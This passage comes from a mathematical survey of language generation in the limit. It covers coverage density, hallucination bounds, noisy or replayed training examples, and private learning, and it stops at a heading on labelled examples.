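All these results concern which strings a generator could output, not how often it outputs them. The standard formula for a language model's token probabilities never gives exactly zero, so the model could output any string unless the system cuts off unlikely tokens. A model without this cutoff covers all of K but is not valid by the definitions above, even if it makes an error only once in a trillion outputs.

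A simple generator shows how large this gap can be. At step t, it follows Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm with probability 1 − 1/t². Otherwise it picks an unseen string at random from the whole universe, giving each one a positive probability. The set of strings it can output therefore contains every unseen string of K at every step. But it makes fewer than two random picks on average over the whole infinite game, so with probability one it makes only finitely many errors. This works for every countable collection. It doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the generator can also output every unseen invalid string at every step. It also doesn't provide much variety in practice, because it almost never outputs most of the strings in K.

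The impossibility results rule out a single method that stays valid and covers the whole language for every candidate in an unidentifiable collection. They do not imply that any particular model must make errors. A generator built for one language K can have exact breadth for K, and a generator that may omit parts of the language can stay valid. Every finite collection is identifiable, so a learner can achieve exact breadth for it. A learner that also receives labelled examples of invalid strings can do so for every countable collection.

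A separate line of work does give error rates. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) concerns models trained on a finite random sample. Roughly, a model is calibrated if, for each group of strings to which it gives similar probabilities, the group's total probability matches how often such strings really occur. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* summarizes the result, under certain assumptions about the facts and their distribution,

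error rate ≥ R − M − 1/√n, approximately,

where R is the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, M measures how badly calibrated the model is, and n is the number of training examples. If 20% of the facts appear only once in a million examples and M is 5%, the model's outputs are false at least about 14.9% of the time.

If many facts appear only once in the training data, there are probably many more that never appear. A calibrated model has to give these unseen facts about the right total probability, but it cannot tell them apart from false statements that look just as plausible. A model that only repeats facts from its training data avoids generating these false statements, but it is badly calibrated because it gives unseen facts no probability.

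This argument does not involve a collection of candidate languages or any difficulty in identifying one. Its bound also depends on the data. If almost every fact appears many times, R is close to zero and the bound becomes trivial. The impossibility of exact breadth holds however many examples the learner sees, but that result does not provide a rate.

A perfectly calibrated model must give every string of K a positive probability, because a string that it never outputs would have to occur with probability zero. Perfect calibration therefore implies full coverage, but the converse is false. The generator with random picks covers all of K and almost never makes an error. Kalai and Vempala's bound does not apply to it because it puts nearly all its probability on one string at a time.

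In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025) extend the statistical argument by relating a model's error rate to the difficulty of a simpler task, telling valid outputs from invalid ones. They also argue that many benchmarks encourage guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know". A model that declines to answer when unsure can avoid these errors, but it also leaves out some answers that would have been correct.

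## How much of the language can be covered, with or without occasional errors?

Exact and approximate breadth allow a generator to miss at most finitely many strings of K. By that standard, a generator that misses every tenth string fails as badly as one that outputs only powers of two. Kleinberg and Wei instead measured the share of K that a generator covers. For every countable collection, a generator can become valid and still cover half of K.

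### Upper and lower density

Fix an ordering of the strings in K, for instance from the most important to the least. A generator covers a string if it outputs the string before the adversary shows it. Let O be the set of all strings of K that it covers over the whole infinite game. The densities of O in K are

lower density = lim inf (n → ∞) of |O ∩ {first n strings of K}| / n,

upper density = lim sup (n → ∞) of |O ∩ {first n strings of K}| / n.

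Roughly, the lower density is the smallest share the generator keeps returning to as n grows, and the upper density is the largest.

Suppose K is the set of positive integers, and a generator covers 1 to 10, skips 11 to 100, covers 101 to 1,000, skips 1,001 to 10,000, and so on. It covers 910 of the first 1,000 numbers, but still only 910 of the first 10,000. The share covered keeps moving between about 91% and 9%, so the upper density is 10/11 and the lower density is 1/11. A guarantee on the lower density is stronger because it applies to the share of the first n numbers for every sufficiently large n.

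Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can end with both densities at zero, as in the earlier case where it outputs 2, 4, 8, 16, and so on. In that case, each new example rules out the language the algorithm is using, but the algorithm immediately switches to another with an even larger gap.

### Why no generator can guarantee more than half

Even a generator that knows K cannot guarantee a density above 1/2. The adversary can always show the first string of K that neither player has produced. Whatever the generator outputs next comes later in the ordering, so among the first n strings the adversary takes at least as many as the generator. (The adversary must eventually show the generator's strings too, but it can do this at steps so rare that they don't affect the density.)

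This limit arises because the generator and the adversary take turns, so it would apply even if the generator knew K. If the generator may output q strings per step, the limit rises to q/(q + 1), so nine strings per step would allow 90% coverage. Cai and colleagues show that a generator can reach this limit without knowing K.

### Returning to larger languages

A learner that has moved to a small language has to go back to larger ones to keep its density up. But if it returned infinitely often to a language larger than K, it could keep making errors forever.

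Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that avoids this. From some step on, it uses only subsets of K, and it returns to K itself infinitely often. In April 2025 they used it to build a generator with a guaranteed lower density of 1/8. In November, their paper *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* raised the guarantee to 1/2, the highest possible value.

Cai and colleagues later reached 1/2 with a simpler algorithm. It keeps a count τ, which starts at 1 and goes up whenever the learner changes language. After each example, the learner does the following:

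1. If the example refutes the language in use, it returns to the last language in the old chain of critical languages that is still consistent. For the time being, it ignores all languages further down the list.
2. Otherwise, if it has used the same language for 2^τ steps, it looks one language further down the list and switches to that language if it is critical.
3. It outputs the first string of the language in use that neither player has produced.

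No example can refute K, so once K is in the chain, the learner never goes back past it. From some step on, every language the learner uses is therefore a subset of K.

The density is at least 1/2 because each string x that the adversary takes from the language in use after that step can be paired with a different string that the generator covered and that comes earlier in the ordering. The generator's previous output comes before x because the generator chose the first available string and x was available.

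If x is outside the language in use, the learner returns to a larger language L_i, which contains x. Before leaving L_i, the learner had used it for 2^τ steps in a row. Because x was available throughout, all 2^τ outputs came before it in the ordering. Each such loss has a different τ. If w of these lost strings are among the first n strings of K, then n ≥ 2¹ + 2² + … + 2^w, so w is at most log2 n, which means fewer than 20 among the first million strings.

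Apart from these losses and a fixed number of early ones, the generator covers at least as many of the first n strings as the adversary takes. Its share is therefore at least one half in the limit. The Lean proof assistant has checked this proof.

In the example where the basic algorithm outputs only powers of two, the patient learner soon settles on L1, the set of all positive integers, because by the time it considers L_i, the adversary has already shown i + 1, which is not in L_i. The learner then outputs each number one step before the adversary shows it.

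The language the generator names may still need to have very low density at times. Suppose L1 is again the set of all positive integers, and for i ≥ 2, L_i consists of 1 to i and the multiples of 2^i. If the adversary enumerates L_i for long enough, a generator that names a candidate inside the target must name L_i, which has density 1/2^i, because no other candidate lies inside it. The adversary can then show a number outside L_i and continue with a language L_j for a much larger j. Kleinberg and Wei proved that in collections like this the density of the named language must come arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. The total output can still be dense, because the generator can cover many strings of K between these low-density periods.

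Randomness can raise the guarantee above 1/2 if the adversary must fix the order of its examples in advance. The generator reserves blocks of strings and puts each block in a random order. When the adversary shows a string from a block, the generator outputs the first available string in that block's order. The adversary therefore cannot target the strings the generator is about to output, and Cai and colleagues show that the expected density can reach 1 − 1/e, about 63%. No generator can do better. They also show that a generator can achieve these guarantees for any finite number of orderings at once, which is useful when people disagree about which strings matter most.

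### When the adversary shows only part of K

Kleinberg and Wei also studied an adversary that may withhold part of K forever. It enumerates an infinite subset C of K, and C need not be one of the candidate languages. If C has lower density α in K, their generator still ends up producing only valid strings and covers at least α/2 of K.

Here the learner can no longer rely on a single candidate. Suppose the candidates are "all but 1", "all but 2" and so on, K is "all but 7", and the adversary shows only even numbers. Every "all but n" with an odd n then stays consistent forever. All of these except K contain 7, which is invalid, and the learner cannot tell which one is K. But it can intersect several of them. Once it has seen 2, 4 and 6, the first four consistent candidates lack 1, 3, 5 and 7 respectively, so every number in their intersection is valid. By intersecting more and more candidates,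 the learner eventually excludes the missing number, whatever it is.

The guarantee of α/2 is the best possible. Suppose K is the set of positive integers, the adversary shows only the multiples of 10, and these multiples also form a candidate language. A generator that must also succeed when the true language is the multiples of 10 can output only finitely many other numbers. It therefore competes with the adversary for those multiples, and the adversary can limit it to half of them, which is 5% of K.

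### Gaps that density misses

A generator can have high density along one ordering and still leave large gaps. Suppose K is the set of positive integers, and a generator covers everything except the numbers from 2^k to 2^k + k, for every k. It misses only about 210 of the first million numbers, and its density is 1, but the gaps grow without bound. If neighbouring numbers stood for related sentences, the generator would miss ever larger groups of related sentences.

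*Lower Banach density* accounts for such gaps. It is the smallest share that the generator covers of any n consecutive strings of K, in the limit as n grows. These strings can start anywhere in K, not just at the first string. In the example above, the lower Banach density is 0.

In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) proved that, for some countable collections, every generator that becomes valid has a lower Banach density of 0 for some target and enumeration. The proof for ordinary density does not carry over because it pairs lost strings with outputs that may be too far away to fill the gaps those strings leave.

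They also found that a generator can guarantee a Banach density of 1/2 if finitely many rounds of removal empty the collection. Each round removes every language that has a tell-tale when only the languages left at the start of that round count as candidates. Mathematicians say that such a collection has finite Cantor–Bendixson rank. The missing-number collection takes two rounds. The first removes all the "all but n" sets, and the second removes the full set.

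Kleinberg and Wei's later paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, gives a formula for the exact optimum for every target K, whether or not the collection meets this condition. The formula uses chains of candidates, K = L0 ⊋ L1 ⊋ … ⊋ Lr. The adversary first shows only strings from Lr until the generator, which must be valid if Lr is the target, outputs only strings from Lr. The adversary then starts on the next layer, the strings in L_{r−1} but not in Lr, and works its way up to K. In any window, the adversary can take the first string of each layer before the generator knows that the layer is valid. If the window contains d strings of a layer, the generator can therefore be guaranteed at most d/2 of them, rounded down.

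In a window of 100 strings, the generator can still get 50 if there are two layers of 50 strings each. With 20 layers of five, it gets two from each, or 40 in total. With 100 layers of one, it gets none.

With a chain of fixed length, the generator loses at most half a string per layer, which hardly matters in a very long window. The loss remains significant only if the adversary can use longer chains for longer windows and no finite set of examples rules out the harmful chains. Depending on the collection, the optimum for a target can be any number from 0 to 1/2. A single generator can achieve the optimum for every target in the collection.

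An endless supply of smaller candidates does not by itself reduce coverage. In the collection of all sets that lack only finitely many positive integers, no language has a tell-tale, so the first round removes nothing. But every layer except the last is finite, so windows far enough along contain only strings from the last layer, and the formula gives an optimum of 1/2.

### Regions with several dimensions

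A single ordering may not capture which strings are related. Language models usually represent texts as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar texts lie close together. Kleinberg and Wei model this by placing strings on a grid and replacing windows with boxes.

In two or more dimensions, the adversary can sometimes force a Banach density of 0, even if K is the only candidate, by using boxes that contain very few strings for their size. If the density ignores such boxes, and finitely many rounds of removal empty the collection, a generator can again guarantee a density as close to 1/2 as desired.

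A generator may also have to favour some targets over others. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* constructs a collection with a special language K0 in which one generator guarantees a density of 1/4 for K0, and another guarantees 1/2 for each of the other languages. But if a single generator guarantees x for K0 and y for each of the others, then x + y ≤ 1/2. A generator that is optimal for the other languages therefore guarantees no positive density for K0. This happens because wide boxes and tall boxes call for different outputs, and the generator has to choose its outputs before it can determine which kind matters for the target.

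### Groups in proportion

For some purposes, how a generator divides its outputs among groups matters more than how many strings it covers. *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) gives the example of a generator trained on equal numbers of cat, dog and rabbit pictures. If it produced a thousand pictures of cats for each picture of another animal, it might eventually cover all possible pictures, but its users would see mostly cats.

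In Peale and colleagues' model, the generator outputs a probability distribution over strings at each step. The probability of each group of strings must roughly match the group's share of the distinct examples so far. This must hold at every step, whereas the strings only have to be valid from some step on. They justify the difference by pointing out that a learner can check whether its distribution matches the examples, but cannot always check whether its strings are valid.

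This requirement is weaker than breadth in some respects. The generator may leave out a group that makes up only a tiny share of the examples, and it doesn't have to cover any group completely. For every countable collection and any finite number of groups that don't overlap, some generator can meet the requirement.

Infinitely many groups can make it impossible, even when K is known. Suppose K is the set of positive integers, and the groups are successive blocks, each ten times as large as all the earlier blocks together. If the adversary shows the numbers in order, then at the end of each block about 91% of the examples belong to that block. The generator should therefore give the block a probability of about 91%, but every string in the block has already been shown. Peale and colleagues allow infinitely many groups, even overlapping ones, but under an extra condition that excludes such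 cases.

Representation is also harder to compute. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner needs only membership queries, but Peale and colleagues prove that no generator can always achieve representation with finitely many queries per step, even if it can also query which strings belong to which group. This holds even with finitely many languages and groups.

### Errors that never stop but become rarer

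So far, every generator has had to eventually stop making errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) requires only that the share of invalid strings among all outputs tends to zero. It defines *precision* as the long-run share of valid outputs and *recall* as the share of K that the generator covers, so its generators have precision 1 even if they make infinitely many errors.

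Their generator usually follows a version of Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm. At rare steps, such as 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it explores by outputting the first string in the whole universe that neither player has produced. This schedule has 19 exploratory steps in the first million, so exploration adds at most 19 errors there.

Exploration eventually reaches every string of K that the adversary never shows. If the set the adversary shows has upper density β, the generator covers at least 1 − β of K. The main algorithm also guarantees coverage of at least α/3, where α is the lower density of the same set. This is less than the usual α/2 because the adversary can show two strings between consecutive regular outputs when there is an exploratory step between them. The generator is thus guaranteed to cover at least the larger of 1 − β and α/3.

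The table compares the guarantees when α and β are equal.

| Share of K that the adversary shows | Guaranteed coverage with finitely many errors | Guaranteed coverage with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | 35% | 30% |

Exploration gives the better guarantee if the adversary shows less than two thirds of K. In the earlier example with the multiples of 10, exploration raises the guarantee from 5% to 90%. If the adversary shows all of K, exploration can't raise the guarantee above one half, because that limit applies even to a generator that knows K.

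The limit disappears if the generator may also repeat examples. Strauss and colleagues show that it can then output every string of K at some point, while the share of invalid outputs still tends to zero. Allowing any fixed share of outputs to be repetitions, such as one in a hundred, is enough.

These guarantees don't limit how long the generator may take. If it explores only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, its hundredth exploratory output comes at step 2^100. A user would never see most of the strings that count towards its coverage.

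### Coverage with deadlines

In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) give each string a deadline, so that the i-th string of K counts only if the generator outputs it by step D(i). They prove that for some collections, a generator that makes only finitely many errors can't guarantee any positive lower density, however generous the deadlines are.

Suppose L_j consists of the numbers from 1 to j and all powers of two, and the set of all positive integers is also a candidate. The adversary first enumerates L_100. To be valid for this language, a generator must eventually output only its members, which include just 113 of the first million numbers. The adversary continues until the deadlines for the first million numbers have passed. If the generator output many numbers outside L_100 before it stopped doing so, the adversary waits for a later deadline,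 when those numbers make up a negligible share of all the numbers due.

The adversary then shows some of the missing numbers and repeats the process with a much larger j. In the end it shows every positive integer, so K is the full set. But for infinitely many n, the generator has covered almost none of the first n strings in time, although without deadlines it could have caught up later.

If the generator may keep making errors at a rate that tends to zero, it can achieve a lower density of 1/2 for any deadlines that grow faster than linearly. Ganju and colleagues combine Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm with occasional guesses. For each guess, the generator picks a language at random from the beginning of the list and outputs its first unused string. The number of languages it considers grows slowly, so K is eventually among them. From then on, an average of about ten guesses come from K between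 one deadline and the next, which is enough to keep up because only one string falls due in that time.

The number of errors a generator must risk depends on how many strings are due. If D(i) = i², a thousand strings are due by step one million. Ganju and colleagues prove that if the number of errors is negligible compared with the number of strings due, the adversary can force the density to zero. A generator therefore has to risk on the order of a thousand errors in the first million steps, a rate of about 0.1%. By step one billion, the number rises to about 31,600, while the rate falls to about 0.003%. Their algorithm needs somewhat more errors, but the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes.

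With linear deadlines, such as D(i) = 10i, the number of strings due is a fixed fraction of the number of steps. The adversary can then force the density to zero for any generator whose error rate tends to zero. Upper density is much easier to achieve. A generator that eventually stops making errors can reach an upper density of 1/2 even with D(i) = i, because the shares only have to be high infinitely often.

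### When generation itself requires endless errors

Every countable collection allows generation with finitely many errors, but some uncountable collections allow it only with infinitely many. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) measures the limiting share of steps at which the output is not a new valid string. The paper requires the adversary to show a new string at every step so that it cannot raise this share by repeating strings.

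In the main example, the strings sit on an infinite tree in which every node has two children. The root holds one string, each of its children holds two, each of their children holds three, and so on. Each language consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the root.

Once the adversary has shown one string at a node, all the other strings there must be valid. The generator outputs one that the adversary has not yet shown, if any remain, so it can make an error only when the adversary shows the last string at a node. Completing 100 nodes takes at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps, so the generator makes at most 100 errors in the first 5,050 steps. It makes at most 1,000 in the first 500,500, and the error rate tends to zero.

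No generator can do it with finitely many errors. Each time the adversary completes a node, it looks at the generator's output and continues the path to a child whose branch doesn't contain that output. At every level of the tree, the output is therefore either an old string or an invalid one.

With larger nodes and more branches, Panigrahi and colleagues construct, for every β above 0, a collection whose lowest achievable error rate is β. A generator is also no longer guaranteed to cover half of K, because for every β above 0 and every α from 0 to 1/2, some collection has β as its lowest possible error rate and α as its highest possible density. Accepting more errors does not raise the density in these collections.

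Their measure counts steps, so a generator could lower its error rate by repeating one valid string until the adversary shows it, even if a large share of its distinct outputs were invalid. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study generators that are not allowed to repeat an output, and find that the possible error rates and densities vary in the same way.

### Where rare errors are acceptable

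Whether a falling error rate is good enough depends on how much harm each error does. If a proof checker tests every proposed proof, or a laboratory screens every proposed molecule, an invalid string wastes one test. Missing a large part of K could be much worse, because the useful strings may be there. The generators that explore or guess do so at identifiable steps, so those outputs could be marked for review. Marking them would not catch the errors that the main algorithm makes before it becomes valid.

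The number of errors matters more than the error rate when a machine carries out each output immediately and nobody can undo the result, as with a drug dose or a command that deletes data. With deadlines of i², the total number of errors keeps growing even though the error rate keeps falling.

If even one error is unacceptable, a generator that eventually stops making errors isn't good enough, because it may make many before it stops, and there may be no way to tell which was the last. The generator would have to output only strings from the closure from the start, and in the missing-number collection the closure never contains a new string.

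## What if the examples are wrong, missing or the learner's own output?

In the standard game, every example is valid and every string of K eventually appears. Real training text contains mistakes, omits some valid strings and includes text that language models wrote. Generation in the limit tolerates much of this for countable collections, but breadth and fixed thresholds are more easily lost.

### A few invalid examples

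A single invalid example can make Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm fail. Suppose L1 is the set of all positive integers, L2 is the set of even numbers, and K is L2. The adversary shows 3, followed by 2, 4, 6 and so on. The 3 makes K inconsistent with the examples from then on, so the algorithm uses L1 and outputs 1, which is not in K, at every step.

Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, studied an adversary who must still show all of K but may insert any finite number of invalid strings. The learner does not know how many strings are invalid or which ones. They proved that generation in the limit is still possible for every countable collection.

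One fix is for the learner to ignore the first half of the examples at every step. If the adversary doesn't repeat examples, the second half keeps growing, and from some point on it contains no invalid strings. But it also lacks many valid strings that appeared early, so the learner needs a method whose threshold doesn't depend on the order of the examples, such as Charikar and Pabbaraju's. In the example above, the second half at step 4 is {4, 6}. Both candidates contain 4 and 6, so the learner intersects the candidates and outputs 8, the smallest even number it has not seen.

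Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, found a simpler repair that changes only the list of candidates, not the algorithm. For every candidate, the learner adds all the languages that result from inserting or deleting finitely many strings. The longer list is still countable. If the adversary inserts 3 into the even numbers, it is correctly enumerating "the even numbers and 3", which is on the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore eventually produces only new strings from that language. Its only invalid strings are the ones the adversary inserted, and once they have appeared, the learner can no longer output them as new.

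This repair needs only membership queries, and it also works if the adversary omits finitely many strings. It also preserves density, because finitely many strings don't change a long-run share, so a generator can still cover half of K.

Identification is less robust than generation. Suppose each candidate language contains every positive integer except one. A learner can identify the correct language from clean examples. But if one example may be invalid, the adversary can list 1, 2, 3, …, which fits every candidate equally well because the invalid example could be any of these numbers. A generator can still succeed by outputting one more than the largest example.

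### Thresholds with invalid examples

A useful threshold must depend on the number of invalid examples. If the candidates are the even numbers and the odd numbers, the adversary can show a million odd numbers and then make the even numbers the target. But if at most i examples are invalid, 2i + 1 distinct examples are enough, because the learner can go with the majority. Raman and Raman showed that every finite collection has a threshold that depends on the number of invalid examples. For countable collections, the threshold may also depend on K.

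In an infinite collection, one invalid example can make a uniform threshold impossible. Suppose the strings fill a grid with infinitely many columns, each infinitely long, and each candidate lacks exactly one column. One valid example is enough for a generator, because every candidate that contains it also contains the rest of its column. Now suppose one example may be invalid. The adversary can show one string from each of a million columns. Whichever column the learner's next output comes from, K may be the language that lacks that column, since at most one of the examples would then be invalid.

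*Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* proves, however, that any collection that is uniformly generatable with one invalid example is also uniformly generatable with any fixed number of them. It proves the same for non-uniform generation.

If a collection of languages is uniformly generatable with one invalid example, it is also uniformly generatable with three. Suppose that any ten distinct examples, at most one of them invalid, leave infinitely many strings that must be valid. To cope with three invalid examples, the learner collects 100 distinct examples and splits them into ten groups of ten. From each group it derives a new string that must be valid if the group contains at most one invalid example. At most one group can contain more than one, so at most one of the ten derived strings is invalid. The learner then applies the same rule to these ten strings.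 This raises the threshold from 10 examples to 100.

When the collection is uncountable, each additional invalid example can matter, as Bai and colleagues found. In the simplest such collection, some candidates contain 0 and every integer from some point upwards, while the others contain every negative integer but not 0. A learner can output negative integers until 0 appears and ever larger positive ones afterwards. If the adversary may insert a false 0, the learner can no longer use its appearance to tell the two kinds of candidate apart, and faces the same difficulty as with the union of C1 and C2, for which no generator succeeds.

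Replacing 0 with the eleven numbers 0 to 10 gives a collection that tolerates ten invalid examples but not eleven, because the learner can wait until all eleven numbers have appeared. Bai and colleagues also found a collection that a learner can generate from if it knows any upper limit on the number of invalid examples, but not if it knows only that the number is finite.

### Infinitely many invalid examples

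If invalid examples never stop arriving, both repairs fail. The second half of the sample may always contain an invalid example, and a list that allowed for infinitely many changes to each candidate would be uncountable. But Mehrotra and colleagues proved that a learner can still generate from every countable collection if the share of invalid examples tends to zero. This holds however much of K the adversary omits, provided it keeps showing new strings.

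Their learner cannot discard a candidate language because some examples lie outside it, so it reorders the list. Each language starts in its usual place and moves down whenever the share of examples so far that lie outside it exceeds a limit, which for L_i could be 1/2^(i+1). K exceeds its limit only finitely often, so it eventually stops moving down. Any language that keeps exceeding its limit sinks below K.

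The learner then intersects languages as in Charikar and Pabbaraju's method, but in the new order. Together, K and the languages that stay above it eventually exclude at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 of the examples. Their intersection therefore contains at least half of the examples and is infinite, so from then on the learner never skips K and every output is valid.

Some collections, even finite ones, can't be generated in the limit when a constant share of the examples is invalid. Suppose there are ten candidate languages, each consisting of the positive integers that don't end in a particular digit. The adversary shows 1, 2, 3, …, so in the long run a tenth of the examples are invalid for each candidate. Every number the learner outputs is also invalid for one of the ten. At least one last digit must appear infinitely often in the learner's outputs, and the adversary can choose the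 language that excludes that digit as the target. With only nine of these candidates, the learner could succeed by always outputting numbers that end in the digit none of them excludes.

Much less noise is enough to harm breadth. Suppose the two candidates are the set of all positive integers and the set of powers of ten. The adversary shows powers of ten at most steps, but at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on it shows the smallest number it has not yet shown. Every positive integer eventually appears, so this is a clean enumeration of the full set. It is also an enumeration of the powers of ten in which the invalid share tends to zero. The learner has to succeed in both cases, so from some point on it can output only powers of ten. If K is the full set, that output has density zero in K. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that generation with positive density is possible for every countable collection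 only if the number of invalid and omitted strings is finite.

Even finitely many invalid examples can prevent breadth if the learner's output set must stay dense at every step. With the same two candidates, the adversary can show powers of ten until the output set contains only powers of ten, then insert one other number and repeat. At each stage, K could still be the powers of ten, so the output set has to become sparse again.

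This damage depends on the adversary showing strings from far down K's ordering very early. Mehrotra and colleagues also considered an adversary whose valid strings at step n must come from the first Mn strings of K, for some constant M. This resembles curriculum learning, which trains on easy examples before hard ones. Under this restriction, a generator can cover nearly 1/(2M) of K if the share of invalid strings tends to zero, even with unlimited omissions. The adversary in the example above would break this rule almost at once if K were the full set, because the tenth power of ten is ten billion.

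### Missing examples

Omissions matter less, since a generator can ignore parts of K anyway. Bai and colleagues proved that any learner with a uniform or non-uniform threshold keeps it when the adversary omits strings, even infinitely many. By the time the learner reaches its threshold, it has seen only finitely many examples, and the adversary could still go on to show everything it has left out. The learner's outputs must therefore already be valid. Since every countable collection has a threshold for each language, every countable collection allows generation with infinitely many omissions. (The generator may cover less of K, as Kleinberg and Wei's results on partial enumeration show.)

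A learner without such thresholds can fail. In the earlier example where K was the even numbers, the adversary delayed Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm by showing only multiples of 4. If the adversary may omit the other even numbers, it can do this forever, and the algorithm never stops outputting 1.

For some uncountable collections, an adversary can make every learner fail by omitting a single example. This is true of the collection in which 0 distinguishes the two types of candidate, because the learner cannot tell which type the target is if the adversary withholds 0.

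In the most extreme case, the adversary shows nothing, and the learner must produce a sequence of different strings that eventually all belong to K. For a countable collection, Bai and colleagues proved that this is possible exactly when every finite set of candidates has infinitely many strings in common. The learner's t-th output is then a new string from the intersection of L1 to L_t. This intersection lies inside K once t reaches K's index. The missing-number collection meets the condition, and the learner can output 1, 2, 3 and so on. A collection made up of the even numbers and the odd numbers fails the condition because the two sets have no numbers in common.

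Generating without examples is equivalent to generating with a threshold that doesn't depend on the number of invalid examples. If such a threshold exists, the outputs after it must be valid even when every example before it was invalid, so the examples cannot have helped.

### The learner's own outputs

Language models can deteriorate when their training data includes text from earlier models, a problem researchers call model collapse. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) models this by letting the adversary show either a string of K or any string the learner has already output. The adversary can replay the learner's outputs without limit, so most of the examples may be invalid, but every invalid example must be one of the learner's own errors.

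The table shows which guarantees survive.

| Guarantee | Finite collections | Countable collections | All collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform generation | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Non-uniform generation | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |
| Generation in the limit | Survives | Survives | Can fail |
| Naming a candidate that lies inside K | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

For uniform generation, the learner repeats the first example until it has seen enough distinct examples. The first example must be valid because the learner has not yet output anything for the adversary to replay. Repeating it gives the adversary nothing invalid to replay, so all the examples the learner has seen by then are valid.

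With a non-uniform threshold, the learner doesn't know how long to wait. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive integers and, for each n, a language L_n that consists of 1 to n, 0 and all the negative integers. Suppose also that the learner has a threshold d for the positive integers. The adversary shows 1 to d and from then on repeats each output back to the learner. The learner must keep outputting new positive integers, because the set of positive integers may be the target. But the examples also fit L_d if every example after d is a replay. Once the number of examples passes the threshold for L_d, each output must belong to both languages. They share only the numbers 1 to d, which the learner has already seen, so it has no valid new output.

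Generation in the limit is still possible for countable collections because the adversary must eventually show all of K. However, K's strings may appear only after the learner has output them, when they are no longer evidence about K. Racca and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called Witness Protection. For each pair of candidates that fit the trustworthy examples, the learner picks the first string that it has not yet output and that is in the later candidate but not the earlier one. It does not output this string while both candidates remain possible.

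Suppose L1 contains the odd numbers and the multiples of 4, and L2 contains the even numbers. The learner reserves 2 by never outputting it. If 2 then appears as an example, it cannot be a replay, so it rules out L1, which does not contain 2. If the learner had output 2, the example could have been a replay and would not have ruled out L1. The rest of the method follows Kleinberg and Mullainathan's and needs only membership queries.

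For some uncountable collections, one replayed string is enough to defeat every learner. Racca and colleagues' example builds on the collection in which 0 distinguishes two types of candidate. Here the distinguishing number varies, and marker strings in K indicate which number it is. The adversary gets the learner to output a marker and then replays it. The learner can't tell whether the marker belongs to K, so it can't determine which number to check.

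These results assume that the learner's earlier outputs reappear as exact copies and that it can recognise all of them. Paraphrased text, or text from other models, would be harder to detect. Reserving strings also restricts what the learner may output, and Racca and colleagues leave open how much breadth a generator can keep under replay.

### Replay when the learner names a language

A deployed model can produce many strings, so Racca and colleagues also consider learners that output a candidate language at each step. The candidate language must eventually lie inside K, and the adversary may replay any string from any language the learner has output. They found a collection of four languages for which no learner can succeed. While working on GenLimitLib, Li and Zhang reduced the number to three, using a collection from the research on limited memory.

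Each candidate consists of an infinite set T and two of the three extra strings a, b and c. The adversary first shows a string from T. Suppose the learner names T with a and b. The adversary then enumerates T, a, b and c. If the target K is T with a and c, b is a replay, and if K is T with b and c, a is a replay. The learner sees the same examples in both cases, so it must eventually name a candidate that lies inside both targets. No such candidate exists, because the targets share only T and c, and every candidate contains two of the extra strings. The argument is the same whichever language the learner names first.

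Li and Zhang also found the exact condition for the learner to succeed on a finite collection. After the first example x, the learner names some language L. The adversary can then replay any string in L, so the learner may be unable to tell apart two candidates that contain x and differ only on strings in L. The learner can succeed if and only if, for every possible x, it can choose L so that, for each group of such candidates, some language in the collection is a subset of every member.

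If the condition holds, the learner chooses its later languages so that all their invalid strings are already in L. Any example outside L must then come from K, and the learner can use it to rule out candidates. With N candidates, it changes its output at most N times. Any two candidates meet the condition, so three is the smallest number of candidates for which replay can make the task impossible.

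### Keeping the examples private

Examples may be correct and complete but confidential. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect what the learner reveals. Under ε-differential privacy, changing one example can change the probability of any set of output sequences by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1.

Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit (Extended Abstract)*, apply this requirement to the learner's whole stream of outputs. They give a private algorithm that generates in the limit from every countable collection. However, for some collections of k languages, uniform generation needs only one example without privacy but at least on the order of k/ε examples with it. With 1,000 languages and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 examples.

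No ε-private learner can identify both of two languages that share infinitely many strings and differ in only finitely many, such as all positive integers and "all but 8". Without privacy, the learner can guess "all but 8" until 8 appears, then switch to the full set. But the adversary may show 8 only once. If the learner is certain to settle on the full set after seeing that 8, privacy requires it to have a positive probability of doing so even if another number replaces the 8. K may then be "all but 8", so the learner would have a positive probability of settling on the wrong language.

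Mehrotra and colleagues show that if the examples are instead drawn independently from a fixed distribution, private identification is possible for exactly the collections that a learner can identify without privacy in the adversarial game. When K is the full set and 8 has a positive probability, 8 keeps appearing, so the learner doesn't have to rely on any single appearance.

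## What do examples of invalid strings add?

Suppose someone reliable tells the learner in the missing-number game that 8 is invalid. Only one candidate lacks 8, so the learner knows for certain that K is "all but 8". Valid examples alone could never prove this, because every valid example also fits the full set.

The learner can succeed even if K is the full set and there is no invalid number to report. It guesses the full set until a report arrives and then switches for good. This works only if a report is sure to come whenever a number is missing. Otherwise the learner could not infer anything from the absence of a report.

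### Gold's theorem for labelled examples

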